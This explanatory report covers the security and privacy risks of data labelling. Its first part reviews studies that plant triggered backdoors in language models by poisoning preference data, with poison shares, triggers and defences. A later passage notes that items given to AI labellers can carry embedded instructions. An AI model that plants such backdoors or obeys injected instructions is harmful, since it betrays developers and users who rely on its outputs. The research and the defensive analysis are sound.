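In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one test they rewrote 3 per cent of the preferred answers to mention a brand, a politician or immigration whenever the prompt contained a trigger. The attack's average success ranged from less than 1 per cent to 82 per cent, depending on the model. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, success rose from 8 per cent on the smallest model to 78 per cent on the 14-billion-parameter model, then fell to 54 per cent on the largest. In the Yi-1.5 family, success was low at both sizes tested.

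In a second test, the researchers swapped the better and worse answers in 5 per cent of comparisons, again with a trigger. This damaged helpfulness much more than honesty. On the largest model, the helpfulness score fell by 56 points and the honesty score by 11.

Fu and colleagues found that the logarithm of how often the model mentioned the brand or person rose linearly with the share of poisoned data. By their formula, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data in the Tesla attack on one vulnerable model would increase mentions by only about a sixth (assuming natural logarithms), from a very low starting level. This seems to contradict their conclusion that even a tiny amount of poison can change a model substantially. The large effects came at higher shares.

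### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves. It treats the following quantity as the reward for an answer:

β × log (probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

Training increases this quantity for preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and β controls how strongly the model is kept near its starting point. With DPO, the chatbot doesn't have to generate harmful answers itself during training, because the comparisons already contain them.

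Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, attacked DPO on three models with 7 billion parameters. They added a trigger to some prompts and reversed the preferences between the responses. They needed to poison 4 to 5 per cent of the data when they picked the comparisons at random, about as much as Rando and Tramèr had needed with PPO, but as little as 0.5 per cent when they picked the most influential comparisons. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the Llama 2 model scored 3.42 with the most influential 0.5 per cent poisoned and 3.43 with a random 4 per cent poisoned.

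Poisoning as little as 0.5 per cent of the data again requires an attacker with unusual knowledge. Pathmanathan and colleagues found the influential comparisons by first training a model on the clean dataset. Comparisons chosen for one model did not transfer well to others. Mistral and Gemma shared only 22 per cent of their top 0.5 per cent of comparisons, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Poisoning 0.5 per cent was also much less effective on Mistral, where 1 per cent worked well. Without a trigger, the attack was far harder, and poisoning a carefully selected 25 per cent of the data did about as much as poisoning a random 50 per cent.

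### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has lowered some of the requirements. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used angry language as the trigger instead of a fixed word, so that the backdoor would respond to phrases that were not in the training data. They poisoned 1 or 10 per cent of the harmless comparisons and tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained by DPO gave harmful answers to 72 per cent of violent requests that contained unfamiliar angry phrases. It also gave harmful answers to 24 per cent of ordinary inputs, so the chatbot was not very safe to begin with. The attack also worked under PPO. With the same share of data poisoned, a fixed trigger word produced harmful answers about 62 per cent of the time on models with 2 and 3 billion parameters.

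Rando and Tramèr's 5 per cent figure therefore doesn't apply to every PPO system. Dutta and colleagues attacked smaller models, targeted only violent requests and measured harm differently. Any of these could explain the different result, and a narrower target had already needed less poison in the single-topic attack on murder.

Ratings can affect how a model judges answers more than what it writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test that poisoned 10 per cent of the comparisons used for DPO to make models express negative opinions about AI.

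The models learned to assign higher probability to the poisoned answers, but *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports that this carried over only partly to the answers they generated for new prompts.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) also considers an attacker who can only change choices. It presents a method that takes an existing attack and finds one that changes fewer choices but produces the same reward model.

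In May 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed the problem mathematically. "Offline" means that the developer collects all the comparisons before training begins. They studied DPO on a simplified model in which reversing comparison *i* changes the training gradient, the direction and size of each adjustment, by a fixed vector *v*ᵢ. Let *g* be the gradient that the honest choices would produce if the model already behaved as the attacker wants. The attacker needs a set of reversals that cancels it:

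Σ *v*ᵢ = −*g*

No *v*ᵢ is longer than 2β, so the attacker must reverse at least ‖*g*‖ / (2β) choices, where ‖*g*‖ is the length of *g*. *g* tends to be longer when the target is further from what honest raters want. Yang and colleagues also prove that no attack of a given size can work under certain conditions, for example when the individual reversals are weak and push in very different directions.

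Their experiments were small. They planted a known set of reversals, 7 among 50 comparisons or 10 among 401, and tested whether their software could find it. The software succeeded under favourable conditions, but they did not train a chatbot on the result. They also assumed that the attacker knows the whole dataset.

The table compares the main studies. "Trigger" means that the attacker can add a signal to the prompt.

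| Study | Model size (parameters) | Share poisoned | What the attacker can do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 7 and 13 billion | 0.5% for the reward model, about 5% for the chatbot | Add a trigger and reverse choices | Harmful answers to any kind of request |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 billion | 5% | Reverse choices selected from the whole dataset | Longer answers to 73% of prompts |
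| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 11 billion | 1–5% | Write whole comparisons | Wanted opinions at least twice as common in most tests |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 7 billion | 0.5% selected, 4–5% random | Add a trigger and reverse choices, using a model trained on clean data | Harmful answers |
| Fu and colleagues | 0.5 to 32 billion | 3–5% | Add a trigger and rewrite answers or reverse choices | From almost no effect to 82% success in promoting a name or topic |
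| Dutta and colleagues | 1 to 8 billion | 1% or 10% | Add angry phrases and reverse choices | Harmful answers to violent requests, even with unfamiliar phrases |
| Yang and colleagues | Simplified model | 7 of 50 or 10 of 401 choices | Reverse choices selected from the whole dataset | Software found the planted reversals |

Attackers who can add triggers generally have the lowest shares. A rater who sees only their own tasks and can only pick one of two answers is weaker than any attacker in the table.

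### Whether the share or the number of bad ratings matters

Half a per cent of Anthropic's harmless comparisons is about 212. If an attack's success depends on the share of bad comparisons, an attacker would need 5,000 of them in a dataset of a million. If it depends on the number, 212 would still be enough, at only 0.02 per cent of the data, and one worker could threaten a dataset of any size.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the data, matters in pretraining, when a model first learns from a huge collection of text. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish.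 With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. The attack failed with 100 documents.

They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. When they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that about 200 poisoned examples were enough for an attack to succeed regardless of dataset size, in training where automatic checks replace human raters.

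Souly and colleagues did not test preference ratings, and 250 bad ratings might not be enough. Their attacker wrote the exact text that the model learned to imitate, with hundreds of tokens in each document. A rating records only which of two answers is better. In RLHF, it affects the chatbot indirectly, by training a reward model that then scores answers the chatbot writes itself. Producing gibberish is also simpler to learn than answering any harmful request. The finding applies more directly to annotators who write ideal answers for a chatbot to copy, since supervised fine-tuning uses those answers as they are.

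Studies of ratings don't settle whether the share or the number of poisoned comparisons matters more. Rando and Tramèr thought the share did, because two passes through data with 3 per cent poisoned had less effect than one pass with 5 per cent. But showing a model the same poisoned examples twice is different from giving it twice as many. Most of the other studies changed the share within a dataset of fixed size, so the number rose with it. Baumgärtner and colleagues used two datasets, and poisoning 3,500 comparisons in the larger one (1 per cent) affected the reward model about as much as poisoning 2,000 in the smaller one (4.6 per cent). However, a clean reward model already favoured the planted answers much more on the larger dataset, so the similar effects may not show that the number matters.

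Yang and colleagues' formula helps explain when each should matter. The vector *g* is mostly a sum over all the honest comparisons, so if the developer collects twice as many of the same kind, *g* roughly doubles in length, and so does the minimum number of reversals. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds new comparisons also needs a number proportional to the dataset's size.

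The number of bad ratings may matter more than their share when an attack uses a rare trigger. If honest workers never use the attacker's secret word, their ratings provide little training on how the chatbot should respond to it, so collecting more of them would not do much to oppose the attack. The share probably matters most for attacks without a trigger. For example, an attempt to make the chatbot write longer answers to everyone competes with every honest rating of a long answer. To test this difference, researchers would have to keep the number of bad ratings fixed while adding honest ones.

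### A second rater and other defences

Rando and Tramèr suggest that one worker could write the prompt and another rate the answers, but they did not test this. Suppose that 5 per cent of workers collude and the developer assigns raters at random. The colluders would write 5 per cent of the prompts but rate only 5 per cent of those, or 0.25 per cent of all comparisons. If the honest workers who rated the rest chose the safer answer 70 per cent of the time, the harmful answer would win 33.5 per cent of comparisons with the trigger and 30 per cent of those without it, so the reward model would learn very little from the trigger.

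An honest rater might also report a strange word that kept appearing. But adding a rater shows each conversation to another person, which is a real confidentiality risk when the prompts come from users, as in OpenAI's project with contractors.

Filtering the finished data is less promising. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their planted answers were too similar to ordinary ones for detection to work. Dutta and colleagues tested six existing defences on a 1-billion-parameter model with 10 per cent of its data poisoned. Without any defence, the attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time on unfamiliar phrases. Five of the defences left that rate at 70 per cent or more, and the best one, which blends the model with others, reduced it to 53 per cent. An AI auditor was better at finding the poisoned data when the researchers told it what kind of trigger to look for, but a real developer would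 not know this.

*SAFER* (2025) lists several newer methods that filter preference data, some by comparing the judgements of several models. It also cites a study in which attackers got past conventional defences and manipulated models by reversing only 0.3 per cent of choices. Training methods designed for noisy ratings may not help either. In Fu and colleagues' tests, one such method, rDPO, reduced the attack's average success only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. Another method, IPO, reduced it to 22.7, perhaps because it is less prone to fitting individual examples too closely.

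A developer can also train the reward model and the chatbot on separate data, which is easy with enough prompts. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that this made their attack less effective, which is consistent with Rando and Tramèr's point about reused prompts. Separating the data cannot protect DPO in the same way, because DPO has no separate reward model.

Finally, the developer can search the trained chatbot for triggers. Souly and colleagues recommend more work on this and cite a 2024 competition to find universal backdoors in chatbots. A search can work regardless of who planted the backdoor or at which stage. But the trigger may not be one particular word. Fu and colleagues trained models to be less helpful when the prompt gave the current year as 2024 or 2025, and the models were also less helpful for 2026 and 2027. If the trigger is something like an angry tone, no single phrase defines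 it, although a search might find one of the many phrases that work.

### Trolls in chatbot feedback

Developers can also collect feedback from a chatbot's users, who are closer to an anonymous public crowd than hired raters are. Rando and Tramèr warn that poisoning may be harder to control if developers automatically train on feedback from millions of untrusted users.

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examined messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot made by Meta. Crowd workers judged 31 per cent of the messages to be of poor quality, and 42 per cent of those, or about 13 per cent of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. This shows that a public chatbot attracts many hostile or unserious users, but in this dataset they were not rating answers, and most of them may not have intended to change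 the model.

To test defences, Ju and colleagues simulated a group in which half of the users were trolls. The users labelled messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learned from the labels. The researchers compared filters that judge each label separately with filters that also consider the same user's other labels. The table shows the classifier's error rate, which was 4 per cent when every user was honest.

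| What the trolls did | No filter | Filter by label | Filter by user and label | All trolls removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed most of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Marked everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Labelled at random much of the time | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Sent only subtle unsafe messages and marked them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Looking at the user's other labels helped in most cases, because trolls tend to repeat their behaviour. A similar method found poor messages in the BlenderBot data more accurately than a filter that checked each message alone.

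The last row, where trolls were consistent and chose subtle examples, is the most relevant to poisoning. No filter there did better than ordinary training. Removing every label from suspicious users raised the error rate sharply, to 38 per cent. Everything this filter removed came from trolls, but it missed more than a third of their messages.

A careful attacker could also hide among honest raters. Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model disagreed with about 27 per cent of the original human choices, so a developer who used it to check raters would expect a similar rate of disagreement from an honest worker. A worker who reversed 2 per cent of their choices would raise that rate to only about 28 per cent. Eleven such workers, each rating 1,000 comparisons, could supply the 212 bad ones, and a filter based on each user's record would probably miss them.

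### Whether paid annotators have done this

None of these preference-poisoning studies documents a paid annotator deliberately planting a behaviour in a chatbot. The researchers changed existing datasets themselves. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which applies the same idea to image-generating models, calls an attacker's access to the crowd workforce "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact". Souly and colleagues say that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that the practical feasibility of this is less studied.

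The closest case is the contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst answer. This paid worker sabotaged individual ratings, but there is no sign that they coordinated with others, used a trigger or wanted the chatbot to behave in a particular way.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Backdoors are hard to find, and a developer that found one might not announce it. Unsuccessful attempts would be even harder to recognise, because a few hundred reversed choices look much like ordinary disagreement between raters.

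## Vetted workers, contracts and AI labellers as replacements for the crowd

A requester who does not trust a public crowd can pay for workers whom somebody has vetted, or use an AI model to label the data. Companies that sell managed workforces recommend vetted workers. NextWealth's *The Invisible Risk in Your AI Supply Chain*, a labelling company's marketing article, warns that a single rogue crowd worker could plant a backdoor in a client's model. Sama's *Crowdsourcing Data Annotation* warns that crowd workers might disclose personal information and may not keep their own computers secure. The case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

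1. Nobody can hold an unidentified worker to account.
2. Sensitive data should go only to people whom somebody can hold to account.
3. Vetted workers leak and sabotage less than unvetted ones.
4. Sensitive data should therefore not go to a public crowd.

The two premises about accountability are enough to support the conclusion. The premise about leaks and sabotage still matters because, if it is false, a requester could stop using the crowd, pay more and be no safer.

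### Whether anyone can hold a crowd worker to account

Requesters could not pursue Mechanical Turk workers themselves, but Amazon had the workers' names and tax details, so it could close their accounts or identify them to a court.

Knowing a worker's name is only part of accountability, because somebody also has to notice the leak, trace it to that worker and impose a penalty. Suppose a requester notices one leak in five, traces half of those and penalises half of the workers it traces. A worker who leaks something then has a 5 per cent chance of being penalised (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). If better identification let the requester penalise every worker it traced, the chance would rise only to 10 per cent. Noticing may be the hardest step, since the Roomba photographs had been on social media for two years before journalists reported the leak.

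A leak is harder to trace when several workers have seen the same item. A requester could mark each worker's copy slightly differently, for instance by altering a few pixels, and then match a leaked copy to an account. This works even if the requester has only a worker ID, not a name.

### What laws and platform terms require

Whether sensitive data should go only to accountable people is partly a moral question, but laws and contracts already answer much of it.

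Amazon banned customers from sending confidential, personal or health data to Mechanical Turk, a stricter rule than most laws impose. Before sending a job there, customers had to tick a box agreeing that the workers were "independent contractors located worldwide" who should not receive such data, according to AWS. Customers of Amazon's human review service also had to declare what their data contained, according to AWS's *HumanLoopDataAttributes*.

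The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, does not ban any type of workforce. Under Article 28, an organisation that has another company process personal data for it must choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees of security, and the two must have a contract. The processor may act only on documented instructions, and everyone it allows to handle the data must have a duty of confidentiality. It needs written permission to use subcontractors, who take on the same obligations, and it is liable to the organisation if they fail to meet them. It must also allow audits, and delete or return the data when the work ends.

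A labelling company can sign such a contract, but a requester on an open marketplace would struggle to meet the same terms because it cannot audit thousands of home computers or confirm that every worker has deleted a photograph. Still, Article 28 does not require the requester to know anyone's name. A platform that bound its workers to confidentiality and controlled their access to the data might comply even if its clients knew the workers only by pseudonyms.

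In the United States, rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) set similar terms for health records. A hospital's own workforce, including volunteers and trainees under its direct control, can work with records without a special contract. An outside labeller needs a business associate contract. The contract limits how the labeller may use the records, requires it to protect them and report improper disclosures, and applies the same restrictions to its subcontractors.

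The hospital can avoid these requirements by de-identifying the records. One permitted method is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, provided the hospital has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient. Language models have identified people from redacted interviews, so a hospital that meets this legal standard may still expose some patients.

A company that shows its trade secrets to strangers may lose legal protection for them. Under US federal law, information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. EU law has a similar test. A developer that posts its rules for rating chatbot answers on an open marketplace without a confidentiality agreement would probably have a weak case against a competitor who read them there. Agreements with annotators are useful even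 if they prevent few leaks, because they help the company show that it took reasonable measures.

The law may also depend on where a worker lives. A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts access to bulk sensitive data about Americans by people in "countries of concern", which the rule as issued listed as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It applies, for example, to health data on more than 10,000 people or biometric identifiers of more than 1,000, even if the company has encrypted the data or removed names. A company can hire contractors living in these countries to work with most such data only if it meets security requirements meant to keep the contractors from seeing the data in identifiable form, which would rule out many labelling tasks.

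The Roomba photographs came from contractors in Venezuela, years before the rule existed. A similar project today could fall under it if the images showed enough Americans' faces. A worldwide marketplace would need to verify where each worker was, which is difficult when people rent accounts in other countries.

These rules support the premise that sensitive data should go only to accountable people. Accountability is a minimum requirement, but it is not enough for the most intimate material because it does not prevent exposure. The Sama employees who saw people undressing in smart-glasses footage were identified and supervised.

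### Whether vetted workers leak and sabotage less

Vetted workers are plausibly more trustworthy, because an employee with a regular salary has more to lose than someone earning a few cents per task. But there seems to be no published study comparing leak or sabotage rates between vetted workers and a public crowd.

The companies that make the claim do not supply the figures either. Sama guaranteed 95 per cent accuracy in writing and advertised acceptance rates as high as 99 per cent, but gave no leak rate. NextWealth cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2027 more than 40 per cent of AI-related data breaches in large enterprises will come from "cross-border workforce misuse" and poor privacy oversight. Gartner's prediction, published in February 2025, concerned improper use of generative AI across borders, such as sending sensitive prompts to tools hosted in unknown places.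 Both versions are forecasts, and neither compares workforces.

Known incidents can't show whether contractors and managed suppliers protect data better than an open marketplace does, because nobody publishes how many sensitive items each kind of workforce saw. Most of the leaks described earlier involved contractors or managed suppliers, and only Expensify's receipts clearly reached an open marketplace. But clients probably send more of their sensitive data to managed suppliers, so those suppliers have more to leak.

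A requester could measure the rate of misuse by planting fake card numbers or email addresses in both workforces' tasks and watching for anyone who used them. The test would have to be large, because even if 30,000 viewings produced no misuse, the requester could be only about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 10,000. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2 and 1 in 10,000 would require roughly 235,000 viewings by each workforce, and more if a few workers did most of the tasks. The test would also miss anyone who copied the data without using it.

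The number of workers matters as well as their honesty. Suppose a project needs 100,000 viewings, and a dishonest worker leaks everything they see.

| Workforce | Chance that each worker is dishonest | Chance of at least one leak | Average number of viewings leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 crowd workers, 100 items each | 1% | More than 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 unvetted workers, 10,000 items each | 1% | 9.6% | 1,000 |
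| 10 vetted workers, 10,000 items each | 0.1% | 1.0% | 100 |

Using fewer workers makes a leak much less likely, even without vetting, but the average loss stays the same because each leak is 100 times as large. Vetting that made each worker a tenth as likely to leak data would also cut the average loss to a tenth. The calculation leaves out hacks and careless sharing by the company itself, which caused the Mercor and Scale AI leaks.

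The evidence on sabotage is no better. A managed supplier that sets every label could plant a backdoor in an image classifier more easily than NextWealth's rogue crowd worker could. A managed supplier can check its workers more closely, but Scale AI's trouble with spam in Google's Bulba project shows that some suppliers do not.

### Identity checks and the trade in accounts

Vetting usually begins with an identity check. On Outlier, Scale AI's platform for people who train chatbots, workers may have to provide a government identity document and selfies when they join and at regular intervals afterwards, according to Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025). Scale AI and its contractor Persona can use these to measure the worker's face. They can also use video or audio recordings to check the worker's skills. The policy mentions background checks only for people who opt in.

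An identity check does little if the person who passed it lets somebody else do the work. Outlier pays according to local rates, so an account registered in a rich country is valuable to someone in a poor one. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes the resulting trade on Facebook and WhatsApp, where people offered accounts on Outlier, Prolific and other platforms.

One reporter posed as Bartolome, a resident of Spain. Felix, a man with a Kenyan phone number, asked for Bartolome's personal details and began opening an Outlier account in his name. To hide his location, Felix used a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from someone's home. Residential proxies are harder to spot than ordinary VPNs, whose addresses are well known. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of Bartolome's ID. Felix said he got ten false accounts a day in a WhatsApp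 group of about 1,000 members.

The reporters also tried to buy an account. A seller called Rehan asked for $70, then $30 for software to avoid fraud detection, then another $50. They paid the first $100 and never received the account.

Renting accounts may be more common than buying them. In another test, a reporter posing as a Romanian account holder offered 40 per cent of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer. One, Victor, said he had recently worked on a Canadian account whose owner paid him 50 per cent. Another, Mugo, offered a team of workers but complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

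AlgorithmWatch shows that the trade exists but not how large it is. The sellers had reason to exaggerate, and the reporters never got a working account. Mugo's complaint, if true, suggests that Outlier catches at least some offenders. Outlier did not directly answer whether it could be certain who was doing the work, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts.

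Repeated face scans make renting less convenient, but an owner who keeps half of the income has a reason to be available for them. The people who rent accounts mostly seem to want the wages, and they have a reason to work well because, Victor said, poor work gets accounts suspended. But a thief or saboteur could also rent an account, and any investigation would lead to the owner. A client that relied on the account's Spanish address could also break a rule about where its data may go.

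### Monitored computers and secure sites

Some platforms also monitor the worker's computer. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an Outlier notice of August 2026 under which Scale AI can capture the screen about once a minute on monitored projects and sometimes record video. Scale AI deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, but it can keep video for 90 days. Automated detections can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture.

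Screen captures can reveal a worker who copies data into another window, but not one who photographs the screen with a phone. They also create more copies of whatever the worker was looking at. At one capture a minute, eight hours of work produces 480 images, many of which could show the client's confidential material. The data that hackers stole from Mercor included screenshots of contractors' computers, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated summary.

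A secure site gives the employer more control. NextWealth advertises offices with biometric door locks, no personal phones near sensitive data and no USB access. Workers label data inside the client's cloud system, so no files stay on their machines. These measures should make it much harder to copy thousands of images, although a worker can still remember a name and address. NextWealth also calls the workstations "air-gapped", which normally means cut off from outside networks, but a workstation that receives data from a client's cloud cannot be. A client would need to inspect the site rather than rely on the advertisement.

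### What vetting costs the workers

On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb announced five complaints about Scale AI's Outlier platform in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. It filed them on behalf of individual workers, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*.

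The complaints allege that Outlier tracks workers with advertising and analytics tools, makes them repeat biometric identity checks, and has ignored requests for copies of their data. The Dutch complaint includes a record of one worker's internet traffic on 22 May 2026, which shows connections to trackers from LinkedIn, Google and other companies. The French complaint alleges that the tool Fullstory logged cursor movements and typing, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

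Outlier workers type prompts and answers for unreleased models, so if Fullstory did log what people typed, it may have recorded clients' material too. That would have put at risk the confidentiality that vetting is supposed to protect.

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices, requires consent for them, and uses the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. According to Popular AI, it also said that it does not sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

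Two of Scale AI's documents complicate its reply. Its screen-monitoring notice relies on "legitimate interests" rather than consent as its legal basis under the GDPR, which requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. Workers may refuse monitoring, but then cannot do paid work on projects that require it. The 2025 privacy policy also gives legitimate interests as the basis for identity checks. Under Article 9 of the GDPR, a company that uses biometric data to identify someone also needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent, and legitimate interests is not one. The legality of any biometric identity checks could therefore depend on whether Scale AI separately obtains valid explicit consent.

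The privacy policy also allows Scale AI to share workers' personal information with social media and advertising networks for its own marketing. This sharing has no obvious connection to preventing fraud or protecting confidentiality, so a regulator could accept the identity checks and still object to the advertising trackers. The problem may extend beyond Outlier. *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026) examined nine widely used monitoring products and found that all nine shared identifying worker data with third parties.

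The workers bear these burdens for modest pay. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), by the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia, describes a study of Outlier based on 35 interviews with workers in Europe. They earned about €1,200 a month on average, roughly 30 per cent less than the cost of living, and were not paid for time spent waiting for tasks. Tasks usually had a time limit of about 20 minutes, and pay halved for anyone who went over. This rule probably encourages careless work, which more surveillance would not fix.

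Identified workers may also find it hard to hold a platform to account. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites a report that one crowdwork platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action.

Vetting can also do permanent harm if facial records leak, because a person can't change their face as they would a stolen password. Scale AI can keep facial verification data for up to two years after a worker last uses its services. Mercor faced at least seven class actions after its breach, according to the OECD summary. A requester that pays for vetting therefore shifts some of the privacy risk from the people in its data to the people who label it.

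### Using an AI model as the labeller

An AI labeller is a model that receives the item and the labelling instructions and returns a label. No stranger has to see the item, and there is no paid worker account that someone could rent out.

The requester still needs to know whether the labels are good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test in which several people first label a modest sample. The software leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that person does. The model passes if it does so for at least half of the people, with an allowance for its lower cost. In trials of six models on ten collections of text and images, models could replace people on some tasks but not others.

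A model can match crowd workers more easily than experts, because crowd workers' labels are often less consistent. It could therefore be as good as the crowd and still be worse than trained staff.

A model's labels can also agree well with people's on average and still lead the requester to a wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. The best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three, and small models' labels did so for about half. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but a requester still has to check them on its own task.

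The greatest weakness of AI labellers is that their errors are not independent. As calculated earlier, a majority of five independent workers, each 80 per cent accurate, is right 94.2 per cent of the time. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time and repeats its mistakes, running it five times does not improve its accuracy. Out of 10,000 photographs, the crowd would get about 580 wrong and the model 500. But the model's errors might include all 200 photographs of wheelchair users, while the crowd's independent errors would affect only about 12 of them.

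Using several different models helps less than it might seem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question had four options and errors were spread evenly across the wrong ones, the figure would be 33 per cent. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies made them.

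People can catch shared errors by checking a sample. If one trusted worker checks a random 5 per cent of the 10,000 photographs, the sample will contain about 10 wheelchair users, enough to reveal that the model always gets them wrong. The worker would view 500 photographs, compared with 50,000 viewings if five crowd workers labelled every photograph. The worker should choose a label before seeing the model's, because people tend to accept a chatbot's suggestions.

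AI labellers are least suitable for preference labels, because a model can only predict which answer people prefer.

A model that runs on another company's servers also gives that company access to the data. The company will usually be a processor under the GDPR, and if the data includes health records covered by HIPAA, the requester will need a business associate contract with it. The requester should also check whether the company's staff can read the data, since chatbot providers commonly reserve the right to read consumers' conversations. Running a model on the requester's own computers avoids this, although the best models may not be available to download.

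Human workers can create the same exposure by pasting a task into an outside tool. The rules for contractors on ChatGPT projects forbid even the writing assistant Grammarly, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026).

AI labellers can be poisoned too. A supplier could pass on a backdoor through its model's labels, as the softFLIP experiments showed. Someone who writes the items being labelled could also include instructions to the model, such as "answer 'positive'" in a product review. A human labeller would probably notice and ignore them.

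### Which workforce suits which data

Personal data in its original form should not go to a public crowd, mainly because of the law and the number of strangers who would see it. However, a vetted workforce is not necessarily safe, and a crowd may still suit other kinds of data. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each kind, assuming the requester also meets any legal requirements.

| Data | Suitable labeller | Main precaution | Main remaining risk |
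|---|---|---|---|
| Public images or text with clear answers | Public crowd, or an AI model | Several votes with random assignment, or human checks of a sample | Collusion, or errors the model makes repeatedly |
| People's opinions of harmless chatbot answers | Public crowd with identity checks | A different person writes each prompt | Chatbot use and hidden sabotage |
| Receipts and ordinary documents | A small contracted workforce, or an AI model on the requester's computers | Remove identifiers and show only the part that needs a label | Details that identify someone in combination |
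| Users' private conversations | A small supervised workforce, or an AI model on the requester's computers | Users' clear permission, and redaction before anyone reads them | Exposure to the reader, and identification despite redaction |
| Medical records | The hospital's own staff, or a supplier under a business associate contract | Limit each person to the records they need | Misuse by someone with permission |
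| Intimate images | Software on the user's device that filters them out | Delete them before any labelling | Images that the filter misses |
| Trade secrets and rating guidelines | The requester's own staff, or a supplier under a confidentiality agreement | Restrict access, and check who owns the supplier | Hacks, and a change of ownership |
| Bulk sensitive data about Americans | Workers outside the countries of concern | Verify where the work takes place | Rented accounts and proxies |
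| Labels for a safety-critical model | Two separate workforces, or one workforce and an AI model | Send disagreements to an expert | Errors that both sources share |
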